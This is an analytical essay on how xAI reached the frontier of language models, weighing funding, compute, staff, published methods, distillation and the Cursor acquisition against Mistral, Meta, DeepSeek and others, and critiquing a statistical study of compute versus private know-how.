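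The dates therefore can't establish where xAI got its method, but they do show that OpenAI's secrecy about o1 gave it a lead of no more than five months before xAI offered customers a similar model. Part of what xAI and the others needed to know was that reinforcement learning worked this well, and OpenAI revealed that by releasing o1.

### Training on a rival's outputs

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, the teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 6%, so the student also learns that Sydney is a plausible mistake. Outsiders usually get only the teacher's text, but they can still use it as worked examples for fine-tuning instead of paying experts to write the answers.

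Distilling a rival's model can be very cheap. At $10 per million tokens, roughly the price of a leading model's output in late 2024, ten billion tokens cost $100,000. Pre-training uses thousands of times as much text, so distillation on this scale can't replace it, but ten billion tokens would be a large amount for fine-tuning.

How much a model gains from training on another's outputs depends on what it already knows. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. People rated about 70% of these models' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had hardly improved on tests of factual knowledge and programming. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge.

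Distillation works much better for reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's worked solutions solved 72.6% of the competition problems. The same model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. The distilled model still trailed R1, which scored 79.8%. DeepSeek could also train on R1's full reasoning, whereas OpenAI does not show customers its models' full reasoning. A company that only distils will normally trail the model it copies, and xAI needed its own pre-training and reinforcement learning to pass OpenAI's models on any test.

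Suspicions that Grok was trained on rivals' outputs go back to its first weeks. In December 2023 it refused a user's request, citing OpenAI's policies. Babuschkin said the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and xAI had picked some up by accident. This was plausible, since any developer that trained on recent web pages faced the same problem.

Musk went further on 30 April 2026, when he testified in his own lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and Musk first answered that AI companies generally did this. When Savitt asked whether that meant yes, Musk replied, "Partly," according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. He added that it was standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own.

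Musk was under oath and his answer hurt his own side, so there is little reason to doubt it. But the answer was very short, and he did not give a date or an amount, or name a Grok model. "Validate" could mean that xAI used OpenAI's models to check Grok's answers, which passes on much less than training on their text. His claim that all AI companies distil one another's models is harder to assess, because he had an interest in making the practice sound normal. According to *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models*, people in the industry had widely assumed that American laboratories did this, but xAI's was the first confirmed case. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) also called the practice common, though less and less accepted.

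### How well the record supports each explanation

xAI's use of published methods is the best documented, because anyone can download Grok-1 and inspect it. The hiring is nearly as well documented, and the founders' earlier papers show what they knew. Distillation rests on one word from Musk and a few qualifications.

Published methods are well documented, but that does not make them the most important factor. Thousands of companies could read the same papers in 2023, and very few of them produced a frontier model. The papers explain why xAI did not have to invent much, but not why it succeeded where others with the same papers did not. Its staff and computing power might explain that. Distillation is also a weak explanation, because any paying customer could have collected OpenAI's outputs, although the terms of service forbid using them to build a competing model. Distillation may have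 saved xAI some months of work on fine-tuning, but without dates and amounts this is a guess.

### The purchase of Cursor

In 2026 xAI again turned to another company for something it could not build quickly enough. In March Musk admitted that xAI's coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. On 21 April SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor, whose editor lets programmers work with models from several developers. SpaceX could pay either $60 billion for the company or $10 billion for their joint work. In June it chose to buy the company, and it completed the purchase in August.

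SpaceX wanted a strong coding agent, Fortune (2026) reported, and it had already been training a model with Cursor for several months. That model was Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). xAI already had plenty of chips, so Cursor must have contributed something else. It had engineers who understood coding tools and many paying programmers, and it saw what those programmers did with a model's suggestions. Whether a programmer keeps a change or deletes it and writes something else is close to a score for the attempt, which is what reinforcement learning needs. Grok's conversations on X provide nothing so useful. SpaceX has not confirmed that it bought Cursor for this reason, but the explanation fits how xAI trained Grok 4.5, which worked mostly on software-engineering tasks in the reinforcement learning stage.

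The joint work seems to have helped. SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.6 scored 65.9% on DeepSWE 1.1, up from 54% for Grok 4.5 five weeks earlier. Grok 4.6 still trailed Fable 5 at 70% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73%. On CursorBench, Cursor's own test, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and came within a point of Fable 5. Grok may have become better at the work Cursor's customers do than at programming in general.

SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, about ten times what xAI had spent to reach the frontier, but it paid in shares. That sum was almost 5% of SpaceX's value at the February merger with xAI, but 2.3% by mid-June, after SpaceX went public. The higher valuation made it a good time to buy with shares, so the price is not a reliable measure of how badly xAI needed Cursor.

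The purchase also put Cursor's supply of OpenAI models at risk. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would end the contract on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra, in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gave two reasons for distrusting the new owner. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The second reason rests on OpenAI's reading of his testimony. WIRED quoted him admitting to partial distillation, although it is hard to see how that could have complied with the terms.

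OpenAI did not carry out the threat. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December the two sides announced a new agreement. The editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now gets the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. bdnews24 (2026) reported that the deal includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company has published those protections or the financial terms.

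OpenAI has not explained its change of mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wants more revenue before its own stock market listing, and that SpaceX wants OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Nothing confirms either. But OpenAI evidently found acceptable terms for selling its best model to a company whose owner had admitted training on OpenAI's outputs.

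SpaceX had paid $60 billion for Cursor, a coding tool, and had its own model, Grok, to put in it, but it still wanted Cursor's customers to have OpenAI's. This suggests that SpaceX did not expect Grok to keep those customers on its own. It doesn't necessarily mean that Grok was bad, because programmers liked Cursor partly for its wide choice of models.

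## xAI compared with Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek

xAI had money, fast construction, experienced staff and published methods all at once. To find out how much each of these mattered, one has to look at companies that lacked some of them. If a company had an ingredient and still fell short, the ingredient was not sufficient. If a company came close to the frontier without it, it was not necessary.

Mistral, a French start-up founded around the same time as xAI, had similar talent but about a tenth of the money. Meta had far more money and chips than xAI but still released a disappointing model two months after Grok 3. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, came close to the frontier with mostly home-grown staff and very little computing power.

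The table compares Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek with xAI. The training compute figures for xAI and Mistral are Epoch AI's estimates, while those for Meta and DeepSeek are calculated as six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Mistral's figure is the roughest, because the company has not said how much text it trained on.

| | xAI | Mistral | Meta | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
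| Start | March 2023 | April 2023 | AI laboratory in 2013, first Llama model in February 2023 | July 2023 |
| Origin of leading staff | DeepMind, Google, OpenAI | DeepMind, Meta | Meta's own laboratory | Chinese universities, a hedge fund |
| Money up to early 2025 | $12 billion raised | About $1.2 billion raised | $39 billion of capital spending in 2024 | About $1.6 billion of servers (estimate) |
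| Flagship in early 2025 | Grok 3 | Mistral Large 2 | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3, the basis of R1 |
| Its training compute (FLOP) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Openness at the time | Weights of Grok-1 only | Most weights | Weights | Weights and detailed methods |
| Distance in early 2025 | Two to four months behind | Slightly below GPT-4o of May 2024 | About level with GPT-4o of May 2024 | R1 slightly below o1 of December 2024 |
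| Points behind the leader, October 2026 | 12 (Grok 4.7) | 20 (Large 4) | 2 (Muse Wonder Full) | 19 (V4.1 Flash) |

The last row uses version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis (AA) Intelligence Index, which Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The scores for Mistral and DeepSeek come from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, and Meta's comes from The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. The Free Press Journal does not name a version, but it also gives Opus 5.5 a score of 58, and Artificial Analysis did not announce version 5 until 27 October.

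The money row is harder to compare because Meta's capital spending also pays for the machines that run Facebook and Instagram, and DeepSeek shares its servers with the hedge fund. But in early 2025 DeepSeek ranked second only to xAI despite having used the least computing power of the four on its flagship model, so computing power alone clearly did not decide the ranking.

### Mistral and the money it did not have

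Mistral resembles xAI more closely than Meta or DeepSeek does. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, came from DeepMind, and his co-founders Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample came from Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). Lacroix and Lample were among the 14 people who wrote Meta's first LLaMA paper, so they had very recent experience training a good language model.

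For the first year, the two companies' models were about equally good. The table shows the scores the developers reported on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge.

| Period | xAI's model | Score | Mistral's model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2023 | Grok-1 | 73.0% | Mixtral 8x7B | 70.6% |
| February–March 2024 | Grok-1.5 | 81.3% | Mistral Large | 81.2% |
| July–August 2024 | Grok-2 | 87.5% | Mistral Large 2 | 84.0% |

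Mixtral was arguably more impressive than Grok-1 because it used about 13 billion parameters for each token, compared with Grok-1's 82 billion. By December 2023, Mistral had raised about €490 million, while xAI had sold about $135 million of shares.

xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, and Mistral raised €600 million in June. By August xAI was 3.5 points ahead of Mistral on MMLU, where the best models were already close to the maximum, and the gap grew quickly after that. Grok 3, released in February 2025, scored 75% without its reasoning mode on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Mistral Medium 3, released three months later, scored 57%.

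Economists call this kind of comparison a difference in differences. It looks at how two companies' results changed after one received something the other did not. Lasting differences, such as the founders' talent, affect the results both before and after, so they mostly cancel out. On this evidence, the money mattered a lot. A newcomer with good people and half a billion dollars could match xAI's early models but not Grok 3.

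However, in 2024 xAI also built Colossus, and Mistral settled on a different business. Mistral sells to companies and governments that want to run a model on their own machines, and these customers often prefer a small model that does the job cheaply. Mistral had been good at small models from the start. Its first, Mistral 7B, beat a Llama 2 model almost twice its size on every test the company reported. In *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), Mistral claimed the best ratio of performance to cost for its new models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Part of the gap to Grok 3 may therefore reflect what Mistral was trying to build.

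It also had little choice. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* reported that Mistral trained its flagship of December 2025 on about 3,000 H200 chips. These do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s, so at 40% efficiency they perform

3,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 1.0 × 10²³ operations a day

At that rate, Mistral would have needed 12 years to train Grok 3, which xAI had released ten months earlier.

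Mistral's latest flagship, Large 4, has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 52 billion at a time, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked it the best model from outside the United States and China, but its score of 38 was 20 points below the leader's. It did best on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, where its 82% was the highest score of any model Tom's Hardware lists. Two of the models that did badly on that test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, declined some of the cybersecurity tasks. On another of the three cybersecurity tests, Large 4 scored only 16%.

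Large 4 also shows that Mistral's problem is no longer just the size of its models. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has less than a third as many parameters as Large 4 and scored 42 on the index. It cost $0.25 per task to run, compared with $1.13 for Large 4 at list price. Z.ai evidently had better methods or training data, or used its computing power more wisely.

Mistral has more money now. It had raised about $4 billion by June 2026, against $186 billion for OpenAI and $161 billion for Anthropic, according to figures from PitchBook, which tracks private investment, cited in ServerNews' *Mistral привлёк €3 млрд с оценкой рыночной стоимости более €21 млрд*. In September it raised another €3 billion, bringing its total to about $7.5 billion. That is slightly more than xAI's entry cost, but prices have risen since xAI entered. Mensch told the Financial Times that Mistral would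 have an "amount of compute that is very comparable to what the Chinese labs have", as ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* reports. He did not claim that the new money would bring Mistral level with the American companies.

### What Meta lacked

Meta is the clearest evidence that money and chips are not enough to reach the frontier. Its capital spending in 2025 was $72.2 billion, almost six times that of xAI and X together. It had planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, when xAI had at most about 200,000 chips in Memphis.

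Llama 4, which Meta released on 5 April 2025, was a disappointment. Meta had submitted an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two released models, to Chatbot Arena, where it ranked second. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it. Neither model had a reasoning mode, although OpenAI had shown seven months earlier that reinforcement learning could improve reasoning, and DeepSeek had published a method for doing so in January.

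Meta did not use its chips the way xAI did. In February, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Grok 3*, a newsletter post, expected Llama 4 to follow xAI's example, with training on more than 100,000 H100s. Meta's own figures are much smaller. Maverick uses 17 billion parameters at a time and saw about 22 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

or about one-seventeenth of what Meta had spent on Llama 3.1 405B the year before. Meta gave the training time as 2.38 million chip-hours. Colossus, with 100,000 chips, gets through that many in a day.

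The comparison is slightly unfair to Meta, because Maverick also learned from the outputs of a much larger model, Behemoth. But even Behemoth, which Meta trained on 32,000 chips and never released, would have used only around 5 × 10²⁵ operations, based on its 288 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion training tokens. That is a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. Meta had several times xAI's computing power but used much less than xAI did to train its best model.

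Meta had also lost many of the people who had made Llama good. Lacroix and Lample left in 2023 to start Mistral, and most of their co-authors on the first LLaMA paper had gone by the spring of 2025. Llama 4's weakness could be due to lost staff, too little compute in the main run, or Meta's slow start on reasoning. These explanations overlap, since better researchers might well have argued for a bigger run and an earlier start on reasoning.

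Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acted as if Meta's problem was a lack of talent. In the summer of 2025 he put all of Meta's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He hired Alexandr Wang to run it as part of a $14 billion deal for a stake in Wang's company, Scale AI. By August Meta had hired at least 18 researchers from OpenAI and others from Google, according to *Meet TBD Lab, Meta’s Superintelligence SWAT Team*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Meta offered at least two researchers $1 billion over several years.

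The new division took about eight months to produce its first flagship, Muse Spark, in April 2026. A later version scored 51 on the AA index in July, nine points below the leader. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted Meta among six developers with a model above 50, up from two in early June. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described both Meta and xAI as having closed the gap.

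Their scores did not stay close for long. In October Meta released Muse Wonder Full, which scored 56, two points behind Opus 5.5 and ten ahead of Grok 4.7. But Meta offered it only through a subscription to its coding tool, and the version developers could buy through an API scored 52. In early November, Artificial Analysis also published scores for six kinds of professional work, from finance to engineering. Muse Wonder Full averaged 54.5 across the six, six points behind Opus 5.5 and six ahead of Grok 4.7, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 41.2.

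Meta had the same owner and wealth before and after the hiring, but it changed too much else in those 14 months for the comparison to isolate the effect of staff. It planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and it trained Muse Wonder in a new gigawatt-scale data centre called Prometheus. Zuckerberg credited both "a large amount of compute and investment" and "very rigorous scientific work", according to Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*. Meta's case still shows that a company can have ample chips and cash for two years without reaching the frontier, and then recover in little more than a year.

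### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek is the best counterexample to the idea that a newcomer has to hire from OpenAI or Google. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

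DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when newspapers reported that it had trained a rival to OpenAI's models for $5.6 million. It had published that figure a month earlier for V3, the model R1 was built on, and had explained the calculation. According to heise's *DeepSeek*, training V3 took just under 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek owned the chips rather than renting them, and 2,048 of them would cost about $66 million at the $32,000 each assumed in xAI's estimate.

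The figure excludes earlier research and the small trial runs that decided the design, according to DeepSeek's own report. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* later added this caveat to its analysis, and *How DeepSeek Did It* lists salaries, data and failed runs as further omissions. The figure also excludes the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, for which DeepSeek later gave a cost of $294,000, again only for chip time.

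SemiAnalysis instead estimated the cost of DeepSeek's whole operation, putting its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. TechSpot reports that SemiAnalysis put the number of chips at around 50,000 from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the slower H20. DeepSeek has not confirmed these estimates, and it shares the machines with High-Flyer. But it never ran on a small budget. Wccftech, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in 2021, before American export restrictions applied to them.

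How much cheaper DeepSeek was than xAI depends on which costs one compares. At the same $2 an hour, chip time for Grok 3 would cost $430 million to $640 million, 77 to 114 times as much as for V3. But xAI's total cost of entry was $5 billion to $7 billion, only two to three times DeepSeek's $2.5 billion, the sum of SemiAnalysis' two figures. An investor who wanted to repeat DeepSeek's success would have to consider the total cost.

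DeepSeek's training run was still remarkably efficient. Llama 3.1 405B is a good comparison because Meta also published its chip-hours, and DeepSeek's H800s calculate as fast as Meta's H100s, though they exchange data with other chips more slowly.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
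| Chip-hours | 30.8 million | 2.8 million |

DeepSeek's V3 performed better than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, although its pre-training took only about one-eleventh of the operations and one-eleventh of the chip-hours. DeepSeek's chips therefore did about as much arithmetic per hour as Meta's, and V3 took fewer chip-hours because it needed less arithmetic. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about one in eighteen for each token, whereas Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters.

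DeepSeek also made V3 cheaper to run by compressing the data a model stores about earlier tokens to avoid recalculating it as it writes. V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip that holds 80. The compression requires extra arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that the work of comparing tokens equals the rest of the model's work at about 5,000 tokens in V3, compared with about 50,000 in Llama 3 70B.

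Interconnects thought that only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of optimisation well. DeepSeek may also have benefited from its rivals' models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, though it did not publish the evidence. The leaders were also slow to release their models, which made both DeepSeek and xAI look closer to them than they were. When R1 came out, the most popular model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Interconnects said had finished training nine to twelve months earlier.

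DeepSeek has since fallen further behind than xAI. In June 2026 its V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 44 on version 4.1 of the AA index. It tied with MiniMax M3 for the highest score among open-weight models but was 16 points below Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On version 4.3.2 of the index, an August edition of V4 Pro scored 36, and the smaller V4.1 Flash scored 39.

The Algorithmic Bridge predicted something similar in February 2025, arguing that DeepSeek relied on clever engineering because it had no alternative, and that engineering could not make up for a shortage of 150,000 chips. Liang had also called American export controls his main obstacle. The forecast about DeepSeek was right, but the chip shortage may not be the only reason. xAI fell behind even though it had more chips than it could use. Moonshot, a Chinese developer subject to the same controls as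 DeepSeek, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, which scored 57, three points behind the leader and three ahead of Grok 4.5.

DeepSeek and Mistral look even worse on the newest version of the index. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, Artificial Analysis based 60% of version 5 on private questions or hidden answers so that developers could not train on them. Opus 5.5 again scored 58, but an October edition of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 32. Raschka's (2026) online gallery of model designs lists Mistral's Large 4 at 26, which is 12 points lower than before.

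IT之家 concluded that the old scores owed a good deal to training on public questions. That is plausible, but version 5 also gives more weight to long tasks with tools, and a model can be weak at these even if nobody trained it on the test. DeepSeek did well on FrontierCode 2.0, one of the hardest new parts, in which the maintainers of real software projects judge whether they would accept a model's changes. Its V4.1 Flash passed 28% of the time, more often than any other open-weight model or Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

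### Companies that gave up

Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek are all still in business, but some other start-ups with experienced founders gave up.

Inflection AI is the most instructive case. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, also from DeepMind, and the investor Reid Hoffman. It raised about $1.5 billion, most of it in June 2023, and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s. On 7 March 2024 it announced Inflection-2.5, which by its own figures scored 85.5% on MMLU. xAI's Grok-1.5, announced three weeks later, scored 81.3%. So Inflection then had more money than xAI and probably the better model.

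Twelve days after the announcement, Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff left for Microsoft, which reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had around a million daily users but no obvious way of earning money from them. xAI also had little revenue, but investors gave it $6 billion two months later.

The comparison with Inflection is less about building models than about being able to keep going. Inflection had the staff, the methods and enough computing power to get close to GPT-4. It apparently lacked either investors willing to pay for a much more expensive next step or founders who wanted to ask them. Outsiders can't tell which, because Microsoft's offer may have been attractive enough to end the search for funding.

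The same happened to Character.AI. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, co-founded the company in 2021. In August 2024 Google rehired him and licensed the company's technology for a reported $2.7 billion, and Character.AI stopped building its own large models. Few people knew more about language models than Shazeer, but his expertise was not enough to keep the company competing at the frontier.

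### Xiaomi, a newcomer from another industry

Xiaomi makes phones, household appliances and electric cars, and had revenue of about $50 billion in 2024. It released its first notable language model, with 7 billion parameters, in April 2025. Seventeen months later it released MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters and whose weights anyone can download. Xiaomi reported that the model scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis (AA) index. Tom's Hardware reports a score of 46 on version 4.3.2, the same as Grok 4.7 on that version. The two models also tie at 56 on AA's separate index of cybersecurity tests.

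A phone maker drew level with xAI in less time than xAI had taken to build Grok 3. But both models were 12 points behind Opus 5.5, so the phone maker had not reached the frontier. The tie may also be specific to that version of the tests. IT之家 reported that no model with published weights had scored above 32 on version 5.

Xiaomi had a steady income, so it did not have to persuade investors as Inflection did. It could also study what DeepSeek and others had published, and Luo Fuli, who had helped develop DeepSeek-V2, joined its AI team in 2025. MiMo-V2.6-Pro makes Mistral's position look worse because it is about the same size as Large 4 but scored eight points higher and cost about a ninth as much per task. Xiaomi is much richer than Mistral, but training a model of the same size should not require a much bigger cluster unless it uses far more text.

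### Which ingredients were necessary or sufficient

The next table applies the two tests to the four candidate explanations, with computing power listed separately from money.

| Ingredient | Had it and fell short | Came close without it |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion | Mistral, Inflection, Meta in 2025 | None |
| A training run on the scale of Grok 3's | xAI in 2026, probably | DeepSeek |
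| Fast construction of a data centre | xAI in 2026 | DeepSeek |
| Senior staff from leading laboratories | Mistral, Inflection, Character.AI | DeepSeek |
| Published methods | Mistral, Inflection, Meta in 2025 | None, since everybody had them |

No single ingredient was enough to reach the frontier. Only funding of about a billion dollars or more looks necessary, and that conclusion rests on an estimate of DeepSeek's servers that the company has not confirmed. Comparing these companies cannot show whether published methods were necessary.

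These answers depend on what counts as close to the frontier. R1 scored slightly below o1 on most tests, and DeepSeek never led the Arena as Grok 3 did. If success means taking first place in a broad public comparison, DeepSeek did not succeed, and a very large training run may have been necessary after all. The answers depend just as much on the date. In April 2025, Meta had failed despite its wealth, while DeepSeek had succeeded with much less money, but by October 2026 Meta was 17 points ahead of DeepSeek.

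Good timing probably also helped xAI and DeepSeek succeed in early 2025. The Algorithmic Bridge argued that they arrived just as developers were turning from ever larger pre-training runs to reinforcement learning, which was still cheap and in which OpenAI had only a short head start. But Meta and Mistral could have made the same turn at the same time and were slower to do it, so timing explains little unless one also knows why some companies took the opportunity.

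Luck also makes it hard to tell why one company succeeded and another didn't. Suppose that every well-equipped company has a 50% chance of producing a frontier model, whatever its mix of ingredients. Two such companies would get different results half the time, and an observer would always find some difference between them to explain it.

A single pair of companies, one with an ingredient and one without, is therefore weak evidence that the ingredient matters. Suppose the ingredient raises the chance of success from 30% to 70%. The company with it will succeed and the one without it will fail in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs. If the ingredient makes no difference and both companies have a 50% chance, this will still happen in 25% of pairs. Seeing it once should therefore only about double the odds that the ingredient matters. Four independent pairs with the same result would raise the odds about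 fifteenfold, but these pairs are not independent, because xAI appears in most of them and the companies hired from one another and read one another's papers.

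## Statistical studies of computing power and private know-how

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find out whether the leading developers have private methods that work better than everyone else's, or simply more computing power.

They measured performance by MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, and corrected the scores for guessing. They then fitted this formula to the data:

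log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. The period effect captures improvements that all developers share over time.

The developer effect, which statisticians call a fixed effect, is a constant bonus or penalty for each company. Suppose that compute and release date alone predict scores of 60%, 65% and 70% for a company's three models, and the models actually score 70%, 74% and 78%. The scores exceed the predictions by about the same amount each time (0.43 in log-odds), and that amount is the company's fixed effect. The cause could be better training text, better engineers or distillation from a rival's model, but the regression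 cannot separate these explanations.

### The estimate for xAI

Dividing a developer's effect by 0.79 and raising ten to the result converts the effect into a multiple of compute. The table shows how much more compute a small developer would have needed for the same score.

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Equivalent in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | About 60 times |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | About 60 times |
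| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 times |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 times |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 times |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 times |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 times |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2 times |

xAI comes out slightly ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, but its estimate is nearly worthless. The 95% interval runs from about one-fifth of a small developer's efficiency to 950 times as much. The rule by which Mertens and colleagues chose their main developers implies that xAI had at most three models in the data. On this evidence xAI could have had excellent methods or none worth mentioning.

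The coefficient on compute is more useful. Grok 3 used about 23 times as much compute as Mistral Large 2, by Epoch AI's estimates. According to the formula, this difference adds 1.07 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 60% to 81%. Mistral would have needed methods 23 times as efficient as xAI's to make up for it, and few gaps between companies in the table are that large.

### Why 14–18% and 80–90% can both be right

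The study's two main results seem to conflict. Company effects explain 14–18% of the differences in performance, but compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, while 47% remains unexplained even when the developer and period are known. Much of the unexplained part comes from differences within companies. Among the main developers, a model near the top of the range gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one near the bottom, after allowing for who made it and when. Any single Grok model's score may therefore depend as much on how its training run went as on xAI's general ability.

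The higher figure is compute's share of a single model's score. Mertens and colleagues took the best model of their first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of their last, GPT-4.5, and split each score into the parts of the formula. Compute made up 77% of the first score and 88% of the second. Its share is so large because compute varies much more than the other parts. In their data, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which adds 2.9 to the log-odds, whereas xAI's estimated advantage over a small developer adds 0.9.

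These shares are inexact because they depend on where the count of compute starts, and a logarithm has no natural starting point. The 77% and 88% are both consistent with counting from about 10¹⁸ operations. Counting from 10²³ instead would give about 34% and 78%. The breakdown of the change from one model to the other does not depend on the starting point. The log-odds rose by 2.5, and compute contributed +2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the switch from Meta to OpenAI added 0.3, while the remainder for the individual models subtracted 1.3.

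### Errors in the compute figures

No developer publishes the training compute of its closed models, so Mertens and colleagues used a website's estimates for 16 of them. The website's estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* estimates that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% efficiency, even 100,000 H100s running for 165 days would perform only 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations, one-seventh of the website's estimate.

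With that lower figure and the same coefficient, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.3, and with the smallest cluster and shortest run it falls to 1.7. Compute is still the largest part in either case, but it no longer explains everything. GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency by OpenAI's standards, one of the study's odder results, also disappears.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 doubtful estimates, and compute still came first. But in this check, the compute figure for the best remaining model, DeepSeek-V3, is evidently about 18 times too high. Their figure of 10²⁵·⁸ operations seems to count all of the model's parameters, not just the one in eighteen that it uses for each token.

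The mistake greatly affects the result for DeepSeek-V3, whose log-odds are 1.8 higher than Llama 2 70B's. Compute accounts for 1.5 of that gain in the published decomposition, but would account for only about 0.5 with the right figure and the same coefficient. Most of the gain would then come from better methods and data. The error probably also explains why DeepSeek looks barely more efficient than a small developer in the table, even though its training run took one-eleventh as many operations as Meta's. A corrected regression would have somewhat different coefficients, so these numbers show only the direction and rough size of the problem.

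Epoch AI's estimates would not fully solve this problem. *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with compute inferred from their benchmark scores. A regression on such figures would show that compute explains scores partly because the compute was calculated from the scores.

### Limits of the sample

The sample also contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests, because 770 of the 809 models derive from 211 base models that various developers then adjusted. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions and does not test long tasks or tool use. With a mathematics test instead, compute's share at the frontier fell to about 73–75%, and the efficiency gap within companies grew from 41-fold to 186-fold.

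The study also leaves out reasoning models, because nobody knows how much compute they use while answering. Adding ten of them to the analysis lowered the estimated contribution of compute to progress at the frontier, though compute still mattered most. The omission matters for xAI because Grok 3 got its best launch results with its reasoning mode on, and it matters even more for the period after March 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI made a better model with a smaller final run by concentrating on the later stages of training. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

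### Better methods may attract more compute

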